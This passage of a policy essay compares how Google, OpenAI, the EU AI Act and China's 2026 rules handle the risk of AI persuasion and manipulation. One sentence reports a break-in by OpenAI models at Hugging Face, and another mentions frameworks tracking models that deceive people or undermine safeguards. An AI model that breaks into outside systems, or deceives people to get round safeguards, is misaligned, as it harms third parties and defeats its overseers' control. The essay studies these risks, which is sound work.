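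The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to undo seems the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions change slowly and often change back. But people act on their opinions in the meantime, and nobody can take back a vote after an election. Google also says that harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly, and that society can defend itself. It treats this as a reason against very costly security, but not as a reason to stop tracking the risk, and it recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for biological and cyber threats.

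OpenAI moved to handling persuasion through rules about use and behaviour. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes an updated version built around five values. They include honesty and supporting human agency, which are dispositions. He criticises OpenAI for removing "love humanity" as if it were only a matter of style.

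Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or as part of its existing usage rules. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond to AI persuasion, but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. His objection has some support, because OpenAI also leaves persuasion off its list of "research categories", which are risks that do not yet meet its criteria. However, the list covers some social skills under other names. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy to include tricking people when an attack requires it, and undermining safeguards to include deception.

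This may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The immediate reasons were a model's cyber capabilities and a break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rather than concerns about persuasion.

### How governments regulate them

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly regulates how AI is used. Companies may not use AI to manipulate or deceive people in ways that distort their decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They also may not use it to exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation in this way. These bans don't make a model illegal just because it could manipulate people.

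The Act comes closer to restricting a skill with its ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, but the ban applies only in workplaces and schools, and it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages. The ban therefore leaves out most of the emotional intelligence that language models have.

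China's rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect in July 2026, regulate a type of service, namely products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft that the internet regulator published in December 2025 limited the use of such services by prohibiting providers from designing them to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted.

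But the same draft required providers to be able to recognise users' emotional states, assess how dependent they had become, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. It therefore treated recognising emotions, a social skill, as a safety requirement. A company that had tried to prevent manipulation by removing its chatbot's ability to recognise distress would have needed another system to recognise it.
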